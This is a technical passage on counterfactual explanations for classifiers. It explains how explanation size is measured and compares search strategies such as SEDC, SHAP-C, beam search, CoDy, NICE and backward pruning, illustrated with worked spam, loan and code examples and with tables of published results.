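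*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) does not count changes. It represents the original and altered images as lists of $d$ numbers, takes the difference $\Delta$ and computes its Hoyer sparsity:

$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \lVert\Delta\rVert_1 / \lVert\Delta\rVert_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

Here $\lVert\Delta\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences and $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is 1 if only one number changed and 0 if all of them changed equally. With 100 numbers, four equal changes give (10 − 2)/9, or about 0.89, which cannot be converted into a number of segments or edits.

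### Replacing tokens in code

The difference between deletion and replacement is especially clear in program code, because deleting one name often leaves code that makes no sense. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, Cito, Dillig and colleagues (2021) describe a replacement method they developed at Facebook for models that assess code changes before engineers adopt them. One model predicts whether a change will slow the software down, another whether its test plan should include a screenshot, and a third whether it could let untrusted data spread through the program.

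In one example, a developer replaces a call to the optimised `genStoreHandle` with a call to the more general `genHandle`, and the model predicts a slowdown. The explanation is that the model would not have predicted a slowdown if the new code had called `genSimple` instead. This directs the developer to that one call rather than the rest of the change.

The unit is a *token*, a small piece of code such as a name or symbol, and explanation size is the number of tokens replaced. The search extends the most promising set of tokens one token at a time, much as SEDC does with words. It blanks out all the tokens in each set and uses a *masked language model*, a neural network that fills gaps in text, to generate likely replacements. It then runs the classifier on each version and records any that change the prediction. Generating explanations took from about 30 seconds for small code changes to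 10 minutes for very large ones.

When SEDC deletes a set of words, one query is enough to tell whether the set is valid. This search replaces words instead, so a set can fail merely because the language model never generated the right replacement. An explanation that looks irreducible may therefore contain a smaller set that would have been valid with some other token.

Cito and colleagues use replacements from a language model to keep the altered code natural, since models can give unreliable predictions for code unlike their training data. Their definition also requires the correct answer for the altered code to differ from the correct answer for the original. The search can't check this, but if an engineer sees that an explanation changes something irrelevant, that hints that the original prediction was wrong.

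Before settling on the method, Cito and colleagues showed about ten predictions to each of three engineers. The engineers found an explanation unhelpful if it renamed something in one place but not elsewhere, and confusing if its changes were far apart. The search therefore changes every occurrence of an identifier together and prefers explanations whose changes are close to each other. In one example, it makes two token edits as a single change, replacing `$content` with `$count` both where the function receives the value and where it stores it.

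An engineer would consider a renaming that affects nine places one change, while a literal count of replaced tokens would give nine. In SEDC, deleting "free" nine times also affected nine places but counted as one change. Grouping made one explanation in the later study harder to use, since a participant complained that it contained too many changes. Cito and colleagues attribute such cases to consistent renaming.

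### The user study at Facebook

In the main study, three software engineers and research scientists at Facebook judged explanations for 30 predictions. They rated 25 of the explanations (83.3%) useful or very useful, including nine very useful. In 26 of the 30 cases (86.6%), they correctly judged whether the model was right. Explanations that pointed to irrelevant code or made absurd replacements led them to distrust the prediction.

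These results suggest that engineers can understand such explanations, but they don't show how much the explanations helped. Nobody judged the same predictions without an explanation, and the participants came from teams with a stake in the models. One participant warned of confirmation bias, because an explanation that fits what an engineer already expects can seem convincing.

Cito and colleagues note in a footnote that, anecdotally, changing more than five tokens makes an explanation practically useless, but they did not test this limit. It also works poorly for grouped changes, since a single renaming in six places would exceed it but five unrelated edits would not.

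### Replacement against deletion

However, the five-token limit determined the sample for a comparison with SEDC. Cito and colleagues drew 30 code changes for which experts had written down why untrusted data might spread, and kept only the 11 with an explanation of at most five tokens. The table gives the size of the shortest explanation each method found.

| Tokens in the code change | Replacement | Deletion (SEDC) |
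|---|---|---|
| 234 | 4 | none found |
| 143 | 5 | 4 |
| 274 | 3 | 4 |
| 307 | 2 | 1 |
| 48 | 2 | 3 |
| 315 | 4 | none found |
| 96 | 3 | none found |
| 219 | 2 | 3 |
| 292 | 2 | 3 |
| 301 | 2 | none found |
| 117 | 1 | 1 |

SEDC found no explanation for four of the code changes. Among the seven where both methods succeeded, the best explanation from replacement was shorter in four cases, the best from deletion was shorter in two, and one was a tie. The best explanations total 17 tokens for replacement and 19 for deletion.

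Cito and colleagues report a much larger advantage for replacement, which won or tied in 10 of 11 cases, compared with 2 for deletion. But they first scored explanations on whether they matched the experts' reasons, and compared length only if both methods passed. Two of the researchers judged the matches themselves. SEDC's four failures are also weaker evidence than they look, because the sample includes only code changes that have a short explanation by replacement, so any case where only deletion worked would have been excluded. The results fit the linear example above in that replacement often needs fewer changes, but not always.

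### Counting edits to a text

A search that may insert, delete and replace words needs a count that covers all three. The usual choice is *edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ words of the original and the first $j$ words of the new text. Then

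$$D(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1,j) + 1 & \text{delete a word} \\ D(i,j-1) + 1 & \text{insert a word} \\ D(i-1,j-1) + c & \text{keep or replace a word} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is 0 if the two words at the end are the same and 1 if they differ. The calculation starts from $D(i,0) = i$ and $D(0,j) = j$, because reaching an empty text takes one deletion per word and starting from one takes one insertion per word. Changing "the food was not good" to "the food was awful" has a distance of 2, because it deletes "not" and replaces "good". Moving a word to another position usually costs 2, and deleting nine occurrences of "free" costs 9.

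*A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (Gilo and Markovitch, 2024) uses this distance in a method called TCE-Search. A masked language model generates candidate words to substitute or insert, and a separate operation removes words. The search can also draw on banks of words typical of the desired class and, when the classifier judges whether a review is positive, on antonyms. A second language model filters out unlikely texts. In one example, replacing "best" with "worst" reverses the classification of a ten-word restaurant review. Gilo and Markovitch divide the distance by the number of words in the original, which gives 0.1 here. In a 200-word review, 0.1 would mean 20 edits.

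TCE-Search chooses which text to extend by the lowest value of

$$(1 - w)\,g + w\,h$$

where $g$ is the distance from the original text and $h$ is how far the model's probability for the desired class still has to rise, as a share of the required level. The search first runs with $w = 1$, so it ignores distance and heads for any valid text. It then halves $w$ for each new run, which gives distance more influence, and keeps the closest valid text so far. It starts with the nearest training example from the desired class as a fallback.

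Changing the permitted operations changed the distances considerably. With the same classifiers and search budget, removing the word banks raised the average edit distance on all eight text collections in the study, for example from 0.234 to 0.343 for news articles and from 0.269 to 0.464 for film plots. Removing the antonyms had no significant effect.

Changing the distance measure can reverse a comparison between methods. Gilo and Markovitch compared TCE-Search with MiCE, which uses a language model to rewrite parts of a text, on reviews of up to 256 words. They measured changes by edit distance, the distance between numerical representations of the texts' meaning, and the number of edits to the texts' grammatical structure. Lower values mean smaller changes.

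| Measure | TCE-Search, Yelp | MiCE, Yelp | TCE-Search, Amazon | MiCE, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word edits | 0.56 | 0.266 | 0.448 | 0.32 |
| Meaning | 0.066 | 0.084 | 0.087 | 0.106 |
| Grammatical structure | 0.121 | 0.351 | 0.144 | 0.386 |

MiCE made smaller changes when measured in words, while TCE-Search made smaller changes by the other two measures. The comparison favours TCE-Search in one respect, because it searched for the lowest value of each measure, whereas MiCE only supplied ten candidates and the researchers chose the closest valid one.

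### How to choose and report a unit

Anyone who wants to compare explanation sizes can settle the unit before the search begins, in this order:

1. Choose something that the reader would recognise as one thing, such as a phrase, an identifier, an occupation or a visible part of an object. For images, look at the segmentation first and check whether boundaries cut through important parts.
2. Check that each unit can change on its own. Combine the 0/1 columns for an occupation, and combine all occurrences of an identifier. Keep words separate if a reader might want to know which of them mattered.
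3. Fix the operation and any replacement values. Make sure that the operation has an effect on every unit, since resetting an average income to the average, or painting a black segment black, tests nothing.
4. Repeat the search on some inputs with another reasonable unit or replacement. If the sizes change a lot, report both sets of results.
5. State the unit, the operation and the number of available units together with the size, for example "2 of 37 quickshift segments, blurred". For grouped changes, add the number of individual edits, as in "1 identifier, renamed in 9 places".

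## Other search strategies and the sizes they produce

Two searches that use the same unit and permit the same changes can still return explanations of different sizes, because they test different combinations and stop at different points. SEDC recalculates the score after every deletion and extends the best set so far. Other methods rank all features before deleting any, keep a fixed number of partial sets, return to branches they left earlier, or take new values from another case in the data.

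### Ranking the features first

Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, turned the feature-weighting tools LIME and SHAP into counterfactual methods called LIME-C and SHAP-C. For a text, both take four steps:

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the text, each with some words deleted, and run the classifier on every copy.
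2. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from the words that are present. This gives each word a weight.
3. Sort the words from the highest weight to the lowest.
4. Delete the top word, then the top two, then the top three, and stop when the class changes.

The two methods differ in which copies they make and how they weight them. LIME deletes words at random and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. SHAP chooses and weights its copies so that the results approximate Shapley values. A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over all the orders in which the words could be deleted.

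The explanation size is the length of the shortest successful *prefix*, meaning the top one, two, three or more words of the ranking. A text with 200 different words has only 200 prefixes, so the last step takes little compute. Because the search tests only prefixes, it never tests a set that skips a word ranked above one it includes.

In the spam message, deleting "free" lowers the score by 1 if "prize" is still there and by 5 if "prize" has already been deleted. Each situation arises in half of the possible orders, so "free" has a Shapley value of 3. "Prize" and "winner" also have a value of 3, and "click" has 1.5. Three words therefore tie for first place, and the result depends on how the software breaks the tie. If "free" and "prize" come first, SHAP-C deletes both and returns the minimum-size explanation. If "winner" comes first or second, it returns {winner, free, prize}, which is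 reducible. This happens in four of the six possible orders of the tied words.

A small change to the filter would make the size of SHAP-C's explanation consistent. If "winner" lowered the score by 3.1 instead of 3, SHAP-C would always return three words, and at 2.9 it would always return two. The smallest explanation has two words in both cases. LIME-C would probably return three, because it gives most weight to copies with few deletions. In those copies, "free" or "prize" can often still make up for the other's absence, so both words look less important than "winner".

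Ranking words first can also produce a much smaller explanation than SEDC does. In the 50-word message for which SEDC returns 17 words, deleting either "free" or "prize" alone lowers the score by 0.1, but deleting both lowers it by 6. Each has a Shapley value of (0.1 + 5.9)/2 = 3, ten times that of each other word, so SHAP-C deletes these two first and stops. This works because some of the copies in step 1 lack both words, whereas SEDC begins by deleting one word at a time.

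The advantage does not hold for every kind of interaction. In the three-feature system of Fernández-Loría and colleagues, SHAP-C removes $A_3$ first, as SEDC does, and also ends up with all three features.

### The benchmark on 13 data sets

Ramon and colleagues compared LIME-C, SHAP-C and SEDC on ten sets of behavioural data, such as the films people had watched, and three sets of texts. On each behavioural set they trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) and a nonlinear one (a small neural network). On each set of texts they trained a linear and a nonlinear support vector machine. LIME and SHAP each made 5,000 altered copies per case. SEDC stopped at its first explanation or after 50 iterations, and every method was limited to 30 features and five minutes.

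The linear classifiers are the better test of explanation size because SEDC provably finds a minimum-size explanation for them. LIME-C and SHAP-C had the same median size as SEDC on 12 of the 13 data sets. On the thirteenth, where the task is to predict gender from Facebook data, the median was 4 features for both methods and 3 for SEDC. This difference comes from errors in the estimated weights, since both methods would have matched SEDC on every data set if the weights had been accurate.

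For nonlinear classifiers, nobody knows the true minimum, and the methods differed more. The table shows six of the data sets. Each cell lists SEDC, LIME-C and SHAP-C in that order.

| Data and prediction (nonlinear) | Share explained | Median size | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, gender | 70% / 94% / 90% | 4.5 / 4 / 4.4 | 0.17 / 0.39 / 0.95 |
| LibimSeTi dating site, gender | 77% / 91% / 90% | 2.5 / 3 / 3 | 0.84 / 0.71 / 1.18 |
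| Movielens 1m, gender | 90% / 96% / 96% | 3 / 3 / 3 | 0.35 / 0.72 / 2.49 |
| TaFeng shopping, age | 93% / 100% / 100% | 2 / 2 / 2 | 0.03 / 0.55 / 1.45 |
| YahooMovies, gender | 99% / 100% / 100% | 1 / 2 / 2 | 0.09 / 0.63 / 1.11 |
| Fraud detection | 100% / 100% / 75% | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.02 / 0.65 / 0.05 |

SEDC was usually the fastest and sometimes found shorter explanations, but it failed more often. Ramon and colleagues traced its failures to cases where removing any single feature left the score unchanged. SEDC then had to pick a feature at random, and a few bad picks used up its 50 iterations. On the fraud data, SHAP-C sometimes left every weight at zero when it used 5,000 copies. With 7,000 copies, it explained up to 100% of the cases.

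The median sizes cover only cases that all three methods explained. On the Facebook data, that excludes the 30% of cases in which SEDC failed, along with any long explanations that LIME-C and SHAP-C found for them. The table is therefore of little use for comparing the methods on the hardest decisions.

On the Facebook data, a quarter of SEDC's explanations had more than 13 features, compared with about 9 for LIME-C and 10 for SHAP-C. Ramon and colleagues also give average sizes of 8.34 for SEDC, 3.59 for LIME-C and 4.13 for SHAP-C. The two lower averages don't fit the published quartiles. If the largest quarter of LIME-C's explanations have at least 9 features and the next quarter at least 4, the average must be above 4. It is therefore safer to rely on the quartiles, and the ranking methods' advantage seems smaller there than in the averages.

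On the Flickr data set, all three methods explained the same 29% of the nonlinear decisions. These inputs had about three active features each, few enough for SEDC to try every combination. Most of the other 71% therefore probably can't be explained by removing features alone.

The ranking methods always run the classifier on their 5,000 copies, even when deleting one word would have been enough, but their run times vary less than SEDC's. On the LibimSeTi data, for example, the middle half of SEDC's run times ranged from 0.19 to 3.48 seconds, and LIME-C's from 0.58 to 0.97. These times date from 2020 and are for small classifiers. With a large neural network, the 5,000 runs would take much longer.

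Ramon and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches but did not test the combination. LIME or SHAP would rank the features, and a search like SEDC would try the top ones first but continue after finding its first explanation. On the spam message, that search could find {winner, free, prize} first and then the smaller {free, prize}.

### Ranked prefixes in a 2026 clustering method

Recent work still describes the shortest successful prefix as "the smallest" explanation. *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* (Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim, 2026) presents VoICE, a method for *k-means clustering*, which divides data into groups and assigns each case to the one with the nearest centre. Here, a counterfactual explanation is a set of changes that would move a case into another group.

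VoICE ranks the features by their weight in the clustering. It first allows only the top feature to change and checks whether any permitted value would move the case into the target group. If not, it allows the top two, then the top three, and so on. The paper calls the result "the smallest actionable feature subset capable of producing a valid counterfactual", but the procedure only establishes that no shorter prefix of the ranking works.

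Suppose that grocery spending has the highest weight in a clustering of customers and fresh-food spending the second highest. For one customer, no permitted change in grocery spending is enough to change the cluster, but a change in fresh-food spending would be. VoICE never tests fresh-food spending alone, so it tests the top two features together and reports a size of 2. It also uses the same ranking for every customer, whereas LIME and SHAP compute new weights for each case.

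Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim report average sizes of 1.79 for iris data with 4 features, 2.29 for wholesale customer data with 6 and 3.88 for breast cancer data with 30. The averages combine three versions of the method, one of which gives every feature the same weight and so ranks features only by a tie-break. The sizes are best read as upper limits on the minimum size. An exact search would have been feasible for the iris and wholesale data, since 4 features have only 15 combinations and 6 have 63.

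### Keeping several partial explanations

*Beam search* tests sets of changes one size at a time. It first tests each change on its own, keeps the $b$ with the best scores, and discards the rest. It then extends each remaining set by one change, again keeps the best $b$, and repeats this until a set changes the decision. The number $b$ is the *beam width*. With a width of 1, this is a greedy search. If the beam is wide enough to keep every set, the search tests all combinations in order of size, so the first one that changes the decision has the minimum size.

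For the spam message, beam search needs a width of 3 to find the two-word explanation, "free" and "prize". With a width of 2, the first round keeps "winner" and "click" and discards the other two words. No pair that contains "winner" or "click" is valid, so the second round fails and the third finds explanations of three words. With a width of 3, the first round also keeps either "free" or "prize", and the second round adds the other.

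Unlike SEDC, a beam search cannot return to a set it has discarded, so running it for longer does not help. It misses a smaller explanation if it discards at least one set on every path to that explanation. In the 50-word message, "free" and "prize" rank below the other 48 words after the first round, so the beam would have to be 49 wide to keep one of them.

*Explaining Expert Search and Team Formation Systems with ExES* (Golzadeh, Golab and Szlichta, 2024) uses a beam search to explain systems that find experts. These systems take a query, such as "database management quality", and rank people by their own skills and their collaborators' skills. ExES explains why someone is or isn't in the top ten. In one example, a researcher ranked 11th would have ranked fifth if he also had the skill "analytics", so this explanation has size 1. Other explanations add or remove collaborations, or add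 keywords to the query.

Golzadeh and colleagues set the beam width to 30 and the maximum size to 5, and asked for five explanations per person. They also shortened the list of possible changes before the search began. For keywords, they used a language model to pick the ten most promising. They compared the results with those of an exhaustive search without these shortcuts on two networks, one of computer scientists (DBLP) and one of programmers (GitHub).

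| Permitted change | Network | Average size, ExES | Average size, exhaustive | Seconds, ExES | Seconds, exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove skills | DBLP | 2.23 | 1.53 | 57.5 | 917.1 |
| Remove skills | GitHub | 1.68 | 1.36 | 5.7 | 14.9 |
| Remove collaborations | DBLP | 2.09 | 1.73 | 17.2 | 672.0 |
| Remove collaborations | GitHub | 2.31 | 2.23 | 12.3 | 154.3 |
| Add collaborations | DBLP | 1.33 | 1.12 | 6.2 | 159.8 |
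| Add collaborations | GitHub | 1.54 | 1.03 | 1.5 | 11.8 |
| Add keywords, person outside the top ten | DBLP | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Add keywords, person outside the top ten | GitHub | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Across all types of change, 74% of ExES explanations were as small as the smallest that the exhaustive search found, and 94% were at most one change larger.

The beam is only partly responsible for the difference. A beam search tests every single change in its first round, so it can't miss a one-word explanation that is on its list. With ten keywords and a beam of 30, the first round keeps all ten, and the second round tests every pair. The longer keyword explanations must therefore result from shortening the list. For the query "deep neural training", for example, ExES found that adding "discriminative" and "recurrent" would bring Yoshua Bengio into the top ten. The exhaustive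 search found five single words that would each do the same, including "evidence" and "support". Golzadeh and colleagues argue that the longer explanation makes more sense because both of its words relate to the query.

For skills, the list of possible changes is much longer because ExES can also change the skills of a person's collaborators. The beam does discard sets in the first round here, and widening it increased both the share of smallest explanations and the run time. But the comparison probably overstates the difference in size, because people whose smallest explanation is long are the most likely to be missing from the exhaustive search's average. That search had a limit of 1,000 seconds, and on DBLP it produced only 265 explanations for removed skills, compared with 383 from ExES.

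The published pseudocode can also increase explanation size because it leaves a set in the beam after that set has changed the decision, which lets later rounds extend it. If a user asked for several explanations of the spam label, a search with a beam of 3 would find {free, prize} and then add "winner" and "click" to it in turn. Both of these larger sets would be reducible. SEDC's pseudocode has a line that prevents this.

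### Returning to earlier branches

A *tree search* arranges the possible sets of changes as a tree that starts from the unchanged input, with each branch adding one change. The search can leave a branch and return to it later. *Greedy and CoDy* (Qu, Gomm and Färber, 2024) compared a tree search, CoDy, with a greedy search, GreeDy, on the same predictions.

Both explain neural networks that predict links in a changing network, for example, whether a user will edit a particular Wikipedia page. The input is a list of past events. An explanation is a set of events whose removal changes the prediction, and its size is the number of events in the set. To limit the search, Qu and colleagues considered at most 64 events per prediction, chosen from recent events close by in the network.

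GreeDy tests up to ten events in each round and removes the one that moves the score furthest towards the other prediction. It stops when the prediction changes or when none of the tested events improves the score. If it deleted words from the spam message instead of removing events, it would return three words, as SEDC does at its first success. It can also stop without finding an explanation. If "free" and "prize" were the only words that mattered, and deleting either one alone didn't change the score, the search would end in the first round.

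CoDy uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, a technique that divides its effort between promising branches and neglected ones. In each of up to 300 iterations, it does the following:

1. Start at the trunk and repeatedly move to the branch with the highest selection score, until it reaches a set that it has not tested.
2. Remove the events in that set and run the model.
3. Add new branches, each with one further event removed.
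4. Update the scores of all the branches on the way back to the trunk.

The selection score of a branch is

$$\alpha \cdot \text{progress} + \beta \cdot \text{exploration}$$

Progress measures how far removing the events has moved the model's score towards the other prediction, relative to the original score. Exploration is higher for branches the search has visited less often. Qu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2 and $\beta$ to 1.

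One example in the CoDy paper has three events. The search follows one branch until it has removed all three, and the prediction stays the same. The exploration term then sends the search back to the root of the tree, where it tests removing event 1 alone, and this changes the prediction. The search then ignores all sets of more than one event, since they could not give a smaller explanation. When the search ends, CoDy returns the smallest explanation it has found.

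The spam message has only 15 combinations of words, so CoDy would test them all within 300 iterations and find {free, prize}. With 64 events, there are 2,016 pairs and 41,664 groups of three. CoDy can test only a small fraction of these, so it may miss a smaller explanation because it runs out of iterations.

The table compares GreeDy and CoDy in the versions that test nearby and recent events first. Qu and colleagues report results separately for the model's correct and incorrect predictions. Each cell lists GreeDy first, then CoDy.

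| Data | Model's prediction | Share of predictions changed | Share of candidate events removed | Average model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | right | 20% / 20% | 8% / 6% | 58 / 288 |
| Messages | wrong | 38% / 41% | 4% / 4% | 29 / 245 |
| Forums | right | 46% / 44% | 5% / 8% | 38 / 261 |
| Forums | wrong | 30% / 36% | 4% / 4% | 35 / 256 |
| Wikipedia | right | 14% / 18% | 7% / 7% | 39 / 285 |
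| Wikipedia | wrong | 39% / 53% | 4% / 5% | 22 / 236 |

CoDy needed five to eleven times as many model runs as GreeDy, but it changed more predictions in four of the six settings, with the largest gain for wrong predictions on Wikipedia. On the forum data, GreeDy did slightly better for correct predictions.

Returning to earlier branches did not make the explanations noticeably shorter in this comparison. The two methods are close in most rows, and with 64 candidates, 5% is about three events. But the percentages are a poor measure of explanation size, because when either method finds no explanation, it returns the set that moved the score furthest, and that set counts towards the average. For correct predictions on Wikipedia, more than 80% of the sets in the average did not change the prediction. GreeDy also tends to stop early, which makes its failed sets short. The version of GreeDy that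 tests events in random order has some of the lowest percentages, between 2% and 4%, but it changed at most 11% of predictions.

According to an appendix to the paper, GreeDy was ahead on correct Wikipedia predictions at 300 iterations, and the version of CoDy in the table needed close to 1,000 to overtake it. This contradicts the main results, in which CoDy was already ahead at 300. Either way, CoDy's success rate kept rising well beyond 300 iterations, so the 300-iteration limit lowered it.

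The later conference paper, *CoDy* (Qu, Gomm and Färber, 2025), reports a 16% improvement over the strongest competing method on AUFSC+, a measure that combines success rate and explanation size. Such a score can rise because the search succeeds more often, even if its explanations are no shorter.

### Copying values from a similar case

For tabular data, a search also has to choose new values. *NICE* takes them from the most similar case in the training data that the model correctly placed in the other class. For a refused loan, this would be the most similar applicant whom the bank accepted. *NICE* copies that applicant's values into the refused application, one feature at a time, until the decision changes.

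This search always succeeds, because copying every value makes the application identical to the accepted one. The explanation therefore can't include more features than the number in which the two applications differ. If they differ in 10 features, a search that tries every remaining feature at each step needs at most 10 + 9 + ... + 1 = 55 queries after it has found the similar case. *NICE* stresses speed because some users need explanations almost at once. Belgian customs, for example, processes about 9.5 declarations per second, and officers check many high-risk cases each minute.

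The method has four versions. The simplest copies every value from the similar case, which usually means many changes. Google's What-If Tool, an interactive program for inspecting models, does nearly the same. The other three copy one value at a time and choose the next one by a reward for few changes (sparsity), short distances (proximity) or resemblance to real data (plausibility).

An invented example shows how the reward can affect the size. Suppose that a refused applicant needs 10 more points, and that copying each of these values from an accepted applicant has the following effects:

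| Copied value | Points gained | Distance moved | Points per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 | 0.80 | 10 |
| Debt | 5 | 0.25 | 20 |
| Savings | 3 | 0.12 | 25 |
| Years in job | 3 | 0.10 | 30 |

A search for few changes copies the value that gains the most points. It takes income and then debt, which gives 13 points with two changes and a distance of 1.05. A search for short distances could instead rank the values by points per unit of distance. It would take years in job, savings and debt, which gives 11 points with three changes and a distance of 0.47. A reward for plausibility could add still more changes, for instance by copying occupation along with income because the new income would be unusual in the old job. In experiments on 40 data sets, *NICE* found a similar trade-off between plausibility and keeping changes few or distances short.

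The sparsity version works much like SEDC, so redundant features can cause the same problems. It also takes new values only from the similar case, so even the smallest explanation possible with those values may be larger than the applicant needs. In the opening example, the lender would have accepted an income of £45,000, or an income of £36,000 with £4,000 less debt. Suppose the most similar accepted applicant earns £38,000 and has £4,000 less debt. If an income of £38,000 isn't enough alone, the search has to copy the debt as well, and the explanation has size 2. The search cannot find the single change of raising income to £45,000, because the similar applicant doesn't have that income.

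SEDC for tabular data replaces a feature's value with the average or most common value, so it doesn't depend on one particular neighbour, but it may find no explanation. A case-based method that *NICE* uses as a benchmark starts from similar cases but allows at most two changed features. This limit keeps every explanation short but leaves some decisions without one.

### Following gradients

If the model is a neural network, a search can use the *gradient* of its score, which measures how fast the score changes as each feature changes slightly. One computation covers all the features, whereas SEDC needs a separate query for each. A gradient-guided search slightly changes the feature with the steepest effect, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the decision changes. The explanation size is the number of different features it has changed.

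A search that changes the steepest feature first can change more features than necessary. Suppose a score has to fall by 3. Each unit of feature A lowers it by 2, but A can move by only one unit. Each unit of feature B lowers it by 1, and B can move by five. The search moves A to its limit and then B by one unit, so it returns two changes. Moving B alone by three units would have been enough. This happens even though the model is linear, because a gradient measures a feature's effect per unit of change, not the total effect it could have.

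Other gradient methods move many features together. Like Wachter and colleagues, they minimise a formula that combines the distance from the desired decision with the distance from the original input. The explanation's size then depends on the distance measure, as in the law-school example. Developers can add further terms, such as the one DiCE uses to produce several different explanations for the same case.

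*NICE* points out two difficulties with using gradient-based methods on tabular data. Categories such as occupation have no small steps between them, so the methods need a special encoding and sometimes an extra term that keeps the encoding valid. More seriously, many of the best models for tabular data consist of decision trees, which have no usable gradient. The software then has to estimate one by running the model many times, which cancels most of the reduction in queries.

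### Combining candidates in a genetic search

A *genetic search* starts with a population of altered inputs. It scores each one, keeps the best, and creates new candidates by combining pairs of them and making random changes. The scoring formula determines how much weight small size gets. GeCo, one of the benchmarks in *NICE*, favors candidates with few changed features. Other researchers have adapted NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several aims, to search for different compromises between those aims.

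Combining candidates can bring together changes that a greedy search would never make in succession. On the spam message, one candidate might delete "winner" and "free" while another deletes "click" and "prize". Neither changes the label, but combining them can produce a candidate that deletes "free" and "prize", which does. This depends on chance and on both candidates surviving long enough to be combined, so two runs can return explanations of different sizes for the same message. A search may also stop improving before it finds the minimum because its remaining candidates are too similar.

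### Comparing the strategies

The table summarises what each strategy requires and how it can miss a smaller explanation. In the query counts, $b$ is the beam width and $m$ is the number of features that differ from the similar case.

| Strategy | Information needed | Query cost | What sets the size | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking first (LIME-C, SHAP-C) | Scores | About 5,000 copies, plus one query per prefix | Shortest prefix of the ranking that changes the decision | A highly ranked but unnecessary feature stays in the set |
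| Beam search (ExES) | Scores or ranks | Up to $b$ times the number of possible changes in each round | First round with a success, among the sets kept | The beam discards every part of the smallest set |
| Greedy search (GreeDy) | Scores | 22–58 on average | Number of removals before the prediction changes | An early choice is never reconsidered, or no single removal helps |
| Tree search (CoDy) | Scores | 236–288 on average, with a limit of 300 iterations | Smallest explanation found within the limit | The search runs out of iterations |
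| Copying values (NICE) | Scores and training data | At most $m(m+1)/2$, plus the search for a similar case | Number of values copied before the decision changes | One change would do, but with a value that the similar case lacks |
| Gradient-guided steps | Gradients | One gradient per step | Number of different features moved | A steep feature reaches its limit and others have to make up the rest |
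| Genetic search (GeCo) | Scores | Population size times the number of generations | Weight given to few changes in the scoring formula | The population loses a change that the smallest set needs |

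## Pruning an explanation and checking its size

Many searches, including SEDC, can return explanations that contain unnecessary changes. *Backward pruning* removes these changes after the search has finished. It undoes each change in a valid explanation in turn. If this brings back the original decision, the procedure restores the change before trying the next one. Otherwise, it leaves the change out.

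SEDC's third expansion on the spam message recorded {winner, free, prize}. Pruning this set takes three queries:

| Word put back | Words still deleted | Score | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| winner | free, prize | 4 | Not spam, so "winner" stays in the message |
| free | prize | 9 | Spam, so "free" comes out again |
| prize | free | 9 | Spam, so "prize" comes out again |

The result is {free, prize}, the minimum-size explanation. The first set SEDC found, {winner, click, free}, is already irreducible, so pruning leaves it at three words even though a two-word explanation exists.

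The order in which pruning restores words can also affect the result. Suppose pruning starts with all four words deleted. If it restores "winner" or "click" first, it ends with {free, prize}. If it restores "free" or "prize" first, the other three words all have to stay deleted. Half of the 24 possible orders therefore give a two-word explanation and half give a three-word one. Starting with the words that matter least individually leads to the longer explanation here, even though that order seems sensible.

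### Why one pass is enough for a monotone model

In a monotone model, adding changes never moves the score back towards the original decision, so if a set of changes is invalid, every subset of it is invalid too.

Suppose that pruning ends with the set $E$, and take any change $i$ in $E$. Let $A$ be the set that remained when the procedure tested $i$. Pruning only removes changes, so $A$ contains all of $E$. The procedure kept $i$ because undoing it brought back the original decision, so $A \setminus \{i\}$ is not valid. Since $E \setminus \{i\}$ is a subset of $A \setminus \{i\}$, it is not valid either.

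This holds for every change in $E$. Any proper subset of $E$ leaves out at least one change $i$, so it lies within $E \setminus \{i\}$ and cannot be valid. $E$ is therefore irreducible, and a second pass would remove nothing.

The pass costs one query per change. Checking whether someone else's explanation is irreducible costs the same, provided that the model really is monotone.

### Models where pruning gets stuck

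In an invented example, a lender's model refuses an applicant who is 5 points short of approval. A higher income would add 6 points. The model also deducts 2 points if the applicant lives and works in different towns. Moving house or changing employer alone would trigger this deduction, but doing both would put home and work in the same new town.

| Changes | Points gained | Decision |
|---|---|---|
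| income | 6 | accepted |
| home | −2 | refused |
| employer | −2 | refused |
| income, home | 4 | refused |
| income, employer | 4 | refused |
| home, employer | 0 | refused |
| income, home, employer | 6 | accepted |

If a search returns all three changes, pruning tests the three pairs, and the lender refuses every one. All three changes then appear necessary, although a higher income alone would be enough. Repeating the pass doesn't help, because it tests the same three pairs.

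In other cases a second pass helps, because a change that was necessary when tested can become unnecessary after the procedure undoes a later one. Repeating passes until one removes nothing takes at most $n(n+1)/2$ queries for $n$ changes. Even then, the procedure only establishes that no single change can be removed on its own.

To establish irreducibility for any model, one has to test every smaller part of the explanation. With $n$ changes, that takes up to

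$$2^n - 2$$

queries, leaving out the full set and the empty one. This is 6 queries for three changes, 1,022 for ten and about a million for twenty. SEDC's longest published explanation has 35 words, and at 1,000 queries per second a full check of it would take about 13 months.

Testing the smallest subsets first makes sense because the first valid one is then the shortest explanation within the set. A partial check can also be worth reporting. For an explanation with 20 changes, 1,350 queries are enough to test every subset of up to three changes.

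### Pruning inside a search

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations*, use pruning in a search called CEMSP. It is meant for data such as medical test results, where each feature has a normal range. The permitted changes move abnormal values to the nearest end of that range, so a body mass index of 40 becomes 24.9. CEMSP lists all the irreducible explanations as follows:

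1. A logic solver proposes a set of abnormal features that the search has not yet ruled out, and the search runs the model with those features changed.
2. If the prediction becomes the desired one, a step called Shrink makes one backward pass. The search records the result and rules out every larger set that contains it.
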